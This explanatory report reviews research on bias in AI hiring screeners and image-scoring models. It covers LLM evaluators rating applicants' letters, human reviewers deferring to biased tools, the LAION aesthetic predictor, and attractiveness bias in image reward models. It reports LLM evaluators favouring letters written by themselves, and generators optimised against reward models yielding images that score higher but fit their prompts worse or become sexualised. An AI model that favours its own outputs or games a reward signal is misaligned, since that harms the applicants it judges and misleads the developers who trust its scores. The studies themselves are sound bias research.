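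When evaluators saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above an evaluator's average for the same candidate, and those by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 above. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 below. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini's letters scored 0.05 below average. The evaluators' preference for their own letters became larger relative to the other differences. It was largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and almost zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

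Self-preference does not explain the whole ranking. In head-to-head comparisons that excluded evaluators judging their own letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters still won 56% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B's only 36%.

A letter's similarity to the job advert was the feature most strongly associated with a high score. Readability ranked second, with a much weaker association. Measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did. The evaluators therefore seem to favour certain writing habits more than any hidden mark of who wrote the letter, but the analysis is a regression, so it doesn't prove that any one feature caused the higher scores.

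### Measuring an evaluator's cumulative bias

To compare evaluators, Pagan and colleagues ranked the 11 letters for each candidate by score. An evaluator with no preference among writers would give each of them an average rank of 6. The cumulative bias of evaluator e adds up the distances from that midpoint:

$$B_e = \sum_{w=1}^{11} \left|6-\bar r_{e,w}\right|$$

Here r̄ is the average rank evaluator e gives to writer w's letters. A writer whose letters have an average rank of 4 adds 2 to the total. The measure would be 30 if the evaluator ranked the writers in the same order for every candidate, and about 1.2 if it ranked the letters for 500 candidates at random.

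With letters alone, the evaluators had similar levels of bias, from 9.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 11.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the CV added, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from most biased to least, at 6.3, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10.7 to 14.9 and became the most biased. An employer that tested these models on letters alone could therefore choose the wrong one for screening full applications.

The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a consistent difference of 0.1 points has the same effect as one of 2 points. Ties lower it, because tied letters share their average rank. An evaluator that gave every letter the same score would have a cumulative bias of zero, even if its scores were unrelated to the candidates' quality.

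### Who gains and who loses

The preference for letters written by certain models can push a stronger candidate off a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone, then added letters written by one model for the top 25 and by another for the bottom 25. Even when the same model wrote every letter, adding the letters displaced about two of the top 25. The worst pairing, with Llama-3.1-8B writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, displaced another 1.8 on average. For some evaluators and pairings, the extra loss was as high as 3.2.

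Real applicants would rarely divide so neatly, so the effect should usually be smaller. An interviewer may catch a weaker candidate who was wrongly shortlisted, but a stronger candidate who was left out because of the letter has no way of knowing why.

Pagan and colleagues argue that people who can't afford commercial models will often lose out. The link to income is uncertain, because many companies offer free chatbots. The two local models were also much smaller than the commercial ones, so the study can't separate the effect of running a model locally from the effect of its size. The findings of Xu and colleagues suggest that people who write their own applications may lose more, but Pagan and colleagues did not test human-written letters.

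An applicant's attitude to AI can also affect their chances. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI and showed seven models pairs of versions in both orders. All seven preferred a version that never mentioned AI to one that stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge. The margin (wins minus losses) ranged from 6% to 62% of comparisons.

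All seven models also preferred a résumé that mentioned using AI in neutral terms to one that didn't mention it, by margins of 9% to 81%. This preference may partly reflect a reasonable inference about skills, but it also appeared for jobs such as chef. Open enthusiasm for AI was a less reliable advantage, and two models preferred the neutral version to the enthusiastic one. Because the résumés in each pair were otherwise the same, a slight preference could produce a large margin. When Mao and colleagues compared different candidates, attitudes to AI had a limited effect relative to differences in qualifications.

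## Are people fairer than automated screeners, and do they correct them?

In several field studies, automated screeners treated women and racial minorities at least as well as human recruiters did. In one of these studies, the screeners' scores also predicted applicants' later employment better than the recruiters did. But people do little to correct a biased tool. In a large experiment on racial bias, reviewers mostly chose candidates from whichever group the hiring tool favoured.

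### The human baseline

An employer choosing a screening tool needs to compare it with the current recruiters, who may also be biased. Correspondence studies measure recruiters' bias by sending employers matched pairs of fictitious applications. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) recounts the best-known one, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. The pooled ratio for pymetrics was 0.90, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because real applicants also differ in their qualifications.

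The callback figure is more than 20 years old. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that racial attitudes have improved since then, but are unsure whether hiring discrimination has fallen too. Studies in which people and a tool judge similar applicants therefore offer a better comparison.

Most of the field comparisons, including Cowgill's experiment, favour the tools. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli (2022) in which screening with a simple language model cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds. The ordinary model that Li and colleagues tested is a partial exception, because it selected more women than the recruiters had but far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

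### Who finishes an application, and how people rate it

A tool can also change who applies. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job in the United States. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest, about three-quarters of them men, to type answers to five interview questions. They told some, chosen at random, that AI would evaluate their answers and others that a hiring team would.

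| | Told that people would evaluate | Told that AI would evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Women who finished | 51.6% | 69.4% |
| Men who finished | 60.4% | 47.7% |

Women's completion rate rose by 30 percentage points relative to men's, or 27 after adjusting for applicants' backgrounds. About two-fifths of this shift came from men dropping out. Women's share of completed applications was 29% with AI and 22% without it, though chance could explain the difference. The quality of applications did not detectably change. In a separate survey of tech workers, women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain why more of them finished.

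A second experiment tested how seeing an AI tool's scores affects evaluators' ratings. The researchers asked 507 people working in technology, most with hiring experience, to each rate two male and two female applicants from 0 to 100. When evaluators saw applicants' names, men received an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. Hiding the names removed the gap. When evaluators saw both the names and the tool's scores, which averaged 30 for men and 32 for women, men's lead was 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

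The evidence that the scores reduced the average gap is weaker than this suggests. The gap was significant in one group of evaluators and not in the other, but that doesn't prove the two gaps differ, and when they are compared directly, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The evidence is stronger for the highest ratings, which matter most for a shortlist. At the 90th percentile, the gender gap differed by 6.6 points between the two groups (p = 0.02).

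Evaluators rarely copied the tool. Only 8% of their ratings were within five points of its score, but their average rating fell from 73 to 56, about 40% of the way to the tool's average of 31. As a rough model, suppose evaluators gave the tool's score a weight of 0.4 and their own view a weight of 0.6. Men's lead would then be

$$0.6 \times 2.9 - 0.4 \times 2 \approx 0.9$$

which is close to the observed 1.1. In this model, showing evaluators the scores helps women if the tool is less biased against them than the evaluators are, and harms them if it is more biased. The largest change was among evaluators who believed that men were better at web development. They rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the scores and about the same with them.

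Avery and colleagues also estimated how much bias in a tool would undo the gains from both experiments. Women's share of top-rated applicants would have fallen below its level without AI only when the bias against women in the AI scores reached 25%, and then only among the very highest-rated. Around the median, women would still have been better off with a bias of 100%, because the whole gain there came from the change in who applied. The estimate assumes that applicants and evaluators would not react to the bias.

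The change in who applied may not be reliable. In a later, larger experiment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, invited applicants for three kinds of tech job to record answers to interview questions, again telling some that AI would evaluate them and others that people would. Among 2,466 applicants, this made no significant difference to the gap between men's and women's completion rates.

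The recorded interview itself had a much larger effect. Only 40% of those invited completed one, compared with 68% of a small group invited to a live video interview and 85% of a control group who only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, but there was no such gap in the control group. The earlier applicants typed their answers, so both results could be correct. Still, an employer can't assume that AI assessment will attract more women, and without that effect the 25% estimate is too favourable to the tool.

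### Predicting who would find work

The 2026 study also compared the tool with four professional recruiters on the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool was part of an interview platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used, and its developer had trained it on over 125,000 interviews rated by human experts. It read only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. Both used the same scoring criteria.

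The tool gave women and under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher scores than the recruiters did. The shortlists differed accordingly:

| | All interviewed | Recruiters' top quarter | Tool's top quarter | Tool's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

A more diverse shortlist isn't necessarily less biased. For the top quarter, these shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.84 for women under the recruiters and about 0.65 for men under the tool. With the three kinds of job combined, the recruiters' shortlist would meet the four-fifths threshold and the tool's would not. Whether the tool was unfair to men depends on how well the applicants would have done the work, which nobody measured.

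As a substitute, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later and found profiles for roughly 80% of them. They then calculated how much an applicant's chance of each outcome rose with a score one standard deviation higher:

| Outcome a year later | Tool's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 points | 3.9 points |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | 7.9 points | 1.2 points (not significant) |
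| Senior job title | 6.1 points | −1.2 points (not significant) |

When the researchers used both scores to predict who found a new job or role, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the tool's. But neither predicted much. The tool's score alone explained 2.0% of the variation in this outcome, and the recruiters' explained 0.6%.

The outcomes are also imperfect measures of ability. Applicants may have held a senior title before the interview, and finding a job doesn't show that someone does it well. Other employers may have screened these applicants with the same tool or a similar one. If so, the tool's score would partly predict other tools' decisions, and could do so even if they all made the same mistakes.

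Part of the recruiters' disadvantage may come from how they scored the interviews. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for later answers, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool. Adding the later answers barely improved the recruiters' predictions, which the researchers take as a sign that first impressions influenced the later scores. The recruiters' scores also rose over the working day and became less predictive. Nearly half were between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, which made it hard to tell candidates apart.

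Having more recruiters score each candidate would probably not have closed the gap. When all four recruiters rated the same 100 candidates, their scores correlated at 0.66. If their errors were independent, the average of four scores would correlate with later employment only about 16% more strongly than a single recruiter's score, which would raise the share of variation explained from 0.6% to about 0.8%.

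Some employers also use AI to conduct interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) and Aka and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with AI agents that question applicants in real time. People evaluated the applicants afterwards, so these experiments test a different way of interviewing, not whether AI evaluates applicants more fairly than people do.

### Reviewers follow a biased tool

Employers often rely on human review to catch a tool's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI in hiring said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's summary of an experiment by Wilson and colleagues. The experiment tested whether reviewers correct a racial bias.

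The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed choices from 528 of them. In each of four rounds, a participant read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. Separate raters had judged the four men's work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served mainly as an attention check.

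Participants chose without advice in the first round. In the others, they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The neutral version recommended one White and one non-White candidate, while the severely biased version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers set the moderate level of bias by running three real embedding models on résumés, and also tested the reverse of that bias. Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unqualified candidate always chose more from one group than the other.

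| Recommendation | High-status jobs: tool favoured White men | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: tool favoured White men | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, against White men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
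| Severe, against White men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices didn't differ significantly from the tool's. They corrected severe bias only slightly, and still went along with it in 85% to 91% of cases.

These figures cover 1,526 of 2,300 rounds. Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 rounds because the participant chose the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention. The other exclusions were due to an error in some of the recommendations.

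The experiment's main limitation is that the qualified candidates were about equally good. Participants gave up little by using the recommendation to break a tie, so it doesn't show that they would reject a clearly better candidate on a tool's advice. But a small bias in a screener does much of its damage when candidates are close, and participants did little to correct the bias in those cases.

Participants who said the tool's advice was unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. Severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias that ran against stereotypes changed them by 49 points. People may therefore be more alert to familiar patterns of discrimination than to unfamiliar ones.

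Participants seemed to make less stereotypical choices if they first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people associate racial groups with high or low status. They were about 13 points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. The university's summary describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is tentative. Task order had a significant overall effect on the difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The result also does not show that the test made people less likely to follow the tool.

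It is unclear whether experienced recruiters would resist the bias more. Most of these participants had little or no hiring experience, and those with more did not resist it noticeably better. In the 2024 experiment by Avery and colleagues, evaluators who had hired web developers departed further from the tool's scores. But *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who doubted AI still tended to accept its feedback, even when its recommendations were inconsistent.

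### Reviewers who don't look at the evidence

A reviewer can correct a tool only by looking at the evidence about a candidate. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025) tested how much evidence people look at when they have a choice. The study did not involve AI. Evaluators guessed whether each of five candidates had scored in the top half on a maths and science test. They knew each candidate's gender and the share of men and of women in the candidate pool who had scored that high, which was either 40% or 60% for each gender, depending on the pool.

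Some evaluators could then buy up to five clues about a candidate, each with a 75% chance of being right. Each clue took 5 cents off their bonus, which was $7 for a correct guess and 50 cents for a wrong one. Suppose 60% of a candidate's group had scored in the top half. An evaluator who goes by the group alone has a 60% chance of being right, and one clue raises that to 75%. For an evaluator who receives the bonus, that clue is worth about 98 cents on average, nearly 20 times its price. An evaluator who bought all five clues and followed the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

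Evaluators bought no clues in nearly a quarter of cases. The median number bought was two, although someone calculating the odds correctly would always have bought at least three. Evaluators who had to see all five clues made mistakes in 16% of cases, compared with 25% when the clues were optional.

The evaluators' bias came from comparing the groups, though they showed no overall preference for men or women. When buying clues was optional, a man from a group with a 60% success rate was 6 percentage points more likely to receive a favourable verdict if the women's rate was 40% than if it was also 60%. Women benefited in the same way when the men's rate was lower. The other group's rate should have been irrelevant, because it didn't affect the candidate's own chance of success.

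Evaluators who bought no clues had relied more heavily on such comparisons in their first impressions, so the people who most needed the evidence were less likely to look at it. Seeing all the clues didn't remove the bias completely, because evaluators also interpreted them differently. After a negative clue, they remained more optimistic about a candidate from the stronger group.

A tool's score could discourage reviewers from looking further in the same way, although Coffman and colleagues didn't test this. Reviewers get a quick answer from the score before they have read anything about the candidate, and reading a full application takes far more effort than buying a clue.

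### Final approval and independent judgement

A person can give final approval, accepting or overruling the tool's recommendation after seeing it, or make an independent judgement of the candidate before seeing the recommendation. These two kinds of human review catch different numbers of mistakes.

Take an invented case in which 100 applicants would all do a job well and a tool wrongly rejects 20 of them. A reviewer working alone would also wrongly reject 20% of these applicants, but those mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. The outcome depends on what the reviewer sees:

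| What the reviewer does | Wrongly rejected applicants the reviewer would pass |
|---|---|
| Approves the tool's shortlist | 0 |
| Sees every application with the tool's verdict, and accepts nine verdicts in ten without further thought | 1 or 2 |
| Judges every application before seeing the verdict | 16 |

The first reviewer never sees the rejected applicants, and recruiters at pymetrics's clients probably saw few of them. The second reviewer can reverse rejections but rarely does.

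Independent judgement also introduces new errors. The third reviewer would wrongly reject 16 of the 80 applicants whom the tool passed, leaving the employer with 32 disagreements to settle in all. If the employer always sided with the reviewer, it would still reject 20 suitable people, the same number as with the tool alone. The benefit comes from examining the disputed cases more closely, and it shrinks if the reviewer shares the tool's bias.

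Final approval still makes a named person responsible for the decision, and that person can stop an obvious mistake, such as shortlisting a nurse without a licence. But frequent agreement between reviewers and a tool is poor evidence that the tool is fair, because participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues agreed with tools that had opposite biases.

Disagreements between reviewers and the tool are more informative when reviewers record their verdicts before seeing its scores. If the disagreements are concentrated in one group of applicants, the tool or the reviewers may be biased against that group, and the employer can investigate. To limit costs, the employer can have reviewers assess a random sample drawn from all applicants, including those the tool rejected.

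## What do models that score images reward?

The most closely studied image scorers tend to reward realistic pictures of recognisable subjects, and several also reward attractive faces. Developers use these scores to choose training images and to steer image generators, so a scorer's bias can affect many more pictures than the ones it grades. Steering a generator with some scorers makes women look more sexualised, and steering with others turns Black people in the pictures into White people. The evidence on skin tone alone is weaker. One scorer seemed to give higher scores to darker skin in generated faces, but the effect was smaller and reversed in real photographs.

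### From ratings to a single number

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is one of the most widely used aesthetic scorers. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI. Its founder, a German schoolteacher named Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor to find good-looking images in a collection of 5.86 billion. According to LAION, the predictor estimates how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10.

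Calculating the score takes two steps. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, first converts the image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. A much smaller model then reduces the embedding to a score. LAION's first version was a linear model that learned from 5,000 rated images. The later version has five layers, but IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, a third-party copy, has no non-linear step between them. Without one, the five layers amount to a single weighted sum:

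$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{768} w_i e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is one number in the embedding, $w_i$ is its learned weight and $b$ is a constant. Because the score is a weighted sum, a given change in the embedding moves it by the same amount in every picture. The predictor can't learn that blur spoils a product photo but suits a painting of fog, unless CLIP already represents the two kinds of blur differently. CLIP's embedding also contains information about who or what is in a picture, so the weights can reward the subject as easily as the sharpness.

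LAION used the scores to filter its collection, publishing links to about 1.2 billion images that had English captions and scored at least 4.5. The strictest subset has about 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on the filtered dataset. Other researchers have fine-tuned generators on the strictest subset, or measured a generator's quality by the share of its pictures that score above 6.5. That threshold means little for other versions of the predictor. The first version gave 120 million images a score above 7. Developers now disclose less about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many current generators depend on LAION's scores.

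Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer scorer trained on comparisons in which annotators picked the more aesthetically pleasing of two images. Each annotator completed a whole Swiss-system tournament alone, because mixing several people's standards gave inconsistent results. Each round of such a tournament pairs images with similar records so far, so a reliable ranking needs fewer comparisons.

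Baidu used its scorer to adjust how often images appeared in training, without a fixed cut-off. The company sorted its images into 10,000 visual categories and gave each a share of the training based on its size and overall aesthetic score. Within a category, it trained the generator more often on higher-scoring images. A low-scoring kind of picture can therefore become rare in training even if nobody removes it.

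Baidu accepted only annotators who passed a test of aesthetic judgement, because it found that training could not reliably improve people's sensitivity. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but it may also exclude people whose taste differs from that of whoever wrote the test. On a benchmark of 1,000 images, the new scorer's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the annotators' ranking, compared with 0.29 for LAION's predictor. The benchmark labels were collected in the same way as the training labels, from people with backgrounds in art, design and photography, so the result shows that the scorer predicts those people's taste well but is weaker evidence that it predicts anyone else's.

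### Whose taste did LAION's predictor learn?

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed how Schuhmann built the predictor from its code, its datasets and a video he had posted. He combined three sets of rated images:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Source of the images | An online photography competition | An early image generator | The web |
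| Who rated them | Members of the competition's English-language website | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |

Schuhmann included each dataset once, so one enthusiast's rating of a generated image could count as much as the average of some 210 photographers' ratings. Photographers supplied more than 99% of the ratings, but at most 312 enthusiasts set the targets for 40% of the images. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of the ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, its raters were mostly Western and their taste leaned towards fantasy and science.

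The three datasets also measure different things. The enthusiasts rated each image by itself, while the photographers rated how good an entry was for a theme. Entries on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to receive lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to give grim subjects lower scores regardless of the photograph's quality. Unconventional photographs tended to divide the voters, but the training data included only the average score.

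Schuhmann chose the design largely by eye. He said the simple linear version worked best "just from visual inspection", and that he treated each dataset equally because of his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reflects the taste of one Western man. That seems too strong, because although Schuhmann's taste shaped the design, hundreds of other people supplied the ratings.

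### What passes a cut-off of 6.5?

To find out which images the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues compared captions in the strictest subset with those in the full 1.2 billion. They used pointwise mutual information, which for a given word is

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{word and score} \ge 6.5)}{P(\text{word}) \times P(\text{score} \ge 6.5)}$$

The result is zero if captions with the word pass the cut-off at the same rate as other captions, positive if they pass more often, and negative if less often.

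"Woman" or "women" had the highest value of all the identity terms tested, and 15,706 captions in the strictest subset contained either word. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to pass. The strictest subset had 102 captions with the word "gay" or "gays", 20 with "lesbian", nine with "transgender", two with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than average, while those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims passed less often.

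These results show who remains in the data after filtering, which is what matters to a developer who trains on it. They don't show that the predictor would score a man lower than a woman in an otherwise identical picture. Women may appear more often in kinds of picture that score well, such as portraits. Captions are also a rough guide to content. "White" appears in 9,617 captions in the strictest subset, but many of these uses probably describe a colour. Caption writers may also leave out that someone is White because they take it for granted.

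The researchers then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. The results for ten of the museum's 19 departments show how unevenly they were spread:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 (1.5%) |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 (0.4%) |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 (0.2%) |
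| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 (0.2%) |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 (0.02%) |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 (0.003%) |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western art, with Japanese art as an exception. Of the 177 images, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, and the printmakers Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, both known for landscapes, made 55 of the 177. But a preference for flat pictures would explain the table at least as well. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department, and only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects passed. The researchers acknowledge that the medium may explain part of the pattern.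 To isolate the effect of culture, they would have to compare works of the same medium and subject from different places.

Whatever the reason, a developer who filters with this predictor would lose almost all the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic and Egyptian art. At the overall pass rate, about nine images from Islamic Art and four from the department that covers Africa and Oceania would have passed.

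WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art, allows a comparison within one medium, because most of its 81,444 images show paintings. Scores there depended heavily on style:

| Style | Images | Scored at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 10,733 | 634 (5.9%) |
| Romanticism | 7,019 | 371 (5.3%) |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 646 (4.9%) |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 12 (0.5%) |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 2 (0.1%) |
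| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 0 |

Portraits, landscapes and cityscapes made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that passed by scoring at least 6.5. Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two painters of French street scenes, had 376 of their 384 works pass. Their works made up 0.5% of the collection but about 16% of the images that passed. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works passed, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did.

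Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty. But impressionist paintings, which are far from photographic, had a slightly higher median score than realist ones (5.89 and 5.87). A preference for recognisable scenes in a traditional style would fit both results. Baidu reports, from a small set of hand-picked examples, that the predictor gives excessive scores to anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated images. A preference for photorealism would not explain high scores for anime, but the generated images that AI enthusiasts rated might.

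The researchers also link the results for women to the "male gaze", the tradition in Western art of painting women to please male viewers. The captions give this reading some support, but the WikiArt results give it less because only three of 1,923 nude paintings passed.

### Do people mistake an attractive face for a better picture?

Reward models for images usually learn from people's choices between pictures, and what people think of a face can influence those choices. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested for this influence in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the four faces in each of 20 sets. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality"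 and others by their "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

The researchers first compared only the two real photographs in each set, to rule out flaws introduced by a generator. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were told to judge quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). Asking about quality instead of aesthetics reduced this bias (p = 0.028) but did not remove it.

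Participants rated the faces for attractiveness after ranking them, so a high ranking could have raised the later rating. They also gave higher rankings to faces they found more trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker.

The researchers next asked whether the bias could distort a leaderboard. Sites such as LMArena show users two pictures made from the same prompt, have them pick the better one and convert their choices into Elo ratings. As with the pairwise scores behind most reward models, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. A 400-point lead predicts ten wins for each loss.

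Mannering and colleagues took the more attractive generated face and the less attractive real one from each set, then simulated a contest between the two groups 10,000 times, using the participants' rankings to decide each match. The generated faces had an average attractiveness of 67.9, compared with 34.1 for the real ones, and finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the researchers instead used the more attractive real faces and the less attractive generated ones, with averages of 63.5 and 53.7, the real faces led by about 12 points.

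The paper presents this as evidence that attractiveness can outweigh image quality, assuming that a real photograph is at least as good a picture as a generated one. But the raters may not have noticed any advantage in the real photographs. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead if the two groups were equally attractive. If the two kinds of image looked about equally good, attractiveness mostly decided choices between images of similar quality.

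The researchers also acknowledge that they constructed these contests, so the 124 points measure how far attractiveness could move a ranking in a deliberately lopsided comparison of faces. Real leaderboards include many prompts without people, and no generator is likely to have such a large advantage in attractiveness over its rivals.

### Attractiveness in the preference models

If people's choices have this bias, models trained on those choices should inherit it. Mannering and colleagues used software to edit 100 face photographs, strengthening or weakening one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "pale skin" or "attractive". They scored the 16,000 edited images with five human preference models and measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of each edit.

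| Preference model | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive (equal with pointy nose to two decimals) | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |

The attribute "chubby" correlated negatively with the scores of three models, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.58. Every image in this test had the same caption, "a photo of a face". More detailed captions usually weakened the link between attractiveness and scores, and in ImageReward they eliminated it.

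ImageReward may be less affected because of how its developers collected ratings. They told annotators to consider an image's fidelity, its harmlessness and how well it matched its prompt, and had them rate quality before ranking the images. PickScore's developers asked users to click the image they personally preferred. This contrast fits the difference between the two instructions in the experiment with 47 people, but the models also differ in other ways.

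The researchers ran the same test on CLIP and LAION's predictor for comparison, and attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for either. Several of the preference models started as copies of CLIP, so training on human preferences is a likely source of the bias. But LAION's predictor also learned from ratings of how much people liked an image, which complicates this explanation.

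Editing one attribute can change others or leave visible flaws, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. That is less than the edited images suggest, but still a lot for a trait that should be irrelevant to picture quality.

To reduce the bias, Mannering and colleagues adjusted the scores after the fact:

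$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

S is the original score and A is another model's estimate of the face's attractiveness. The researchers chose β₀ and β₁ to make the new score as independent of A as possible without moving it far from the original. They set these values separately for each of five image generators, using 1,000 images, and tested them on another 9,000. Before the adjustment, the correlations between attractiveness and the scores of the four most biased preference models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Afterwards they ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

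The adjustment takes little effort but has two weaknesses. The attractiveness estimates come from a model trained on particular raters' judgements, so they carry those raters' biases. And in generated images, a distorted eye or misshapen mouth makes the face less attractive and the picture worse, so removing all of the score's correlation with attractiveness could also remove some legitimate information about quality.

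### What happens when a generator chases the score

An image generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. One way to raise the picture's score is to leave the generator as it is and adjust the noise in small steps, a method called ReNO:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\left[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\right]$$

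G is the generator, which turns the noise ε and the prompt p into an image, and R is the reward model's score for that image. K keeps the noise within its usual range, η sets the size of each step and λ sets the weight on the reward. ∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed total rises fastest. Because each step moves toward a higher score, the method shows which changes to an image raise the reward model's score.

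Mannering and colleagues used optimisation to raise the scores that HPSv2.1 gave to images generated from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The average predicted attractiveness of the faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward images that match their prompt, but the optimisation made these faces match theirs less well.

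In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful side effects. They used prompts for full-body photos of men and women in ordinary situations, such as eating a pizza or holding a book, and ran 100 steps of optimisation with three generators. A model then classified each image as neutral or sexually suggestive to some degree.

PickScore had the largest effect. On average, it raised the share of images with suggestive content by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. The classifier that detects suggestive content might flag women's bodies more readily, so a second measure is useful: the share of the visible person that was bare skin, which rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Optimisation sometimes removed the subject's clothes even though the prompt had not mentioned clothing.

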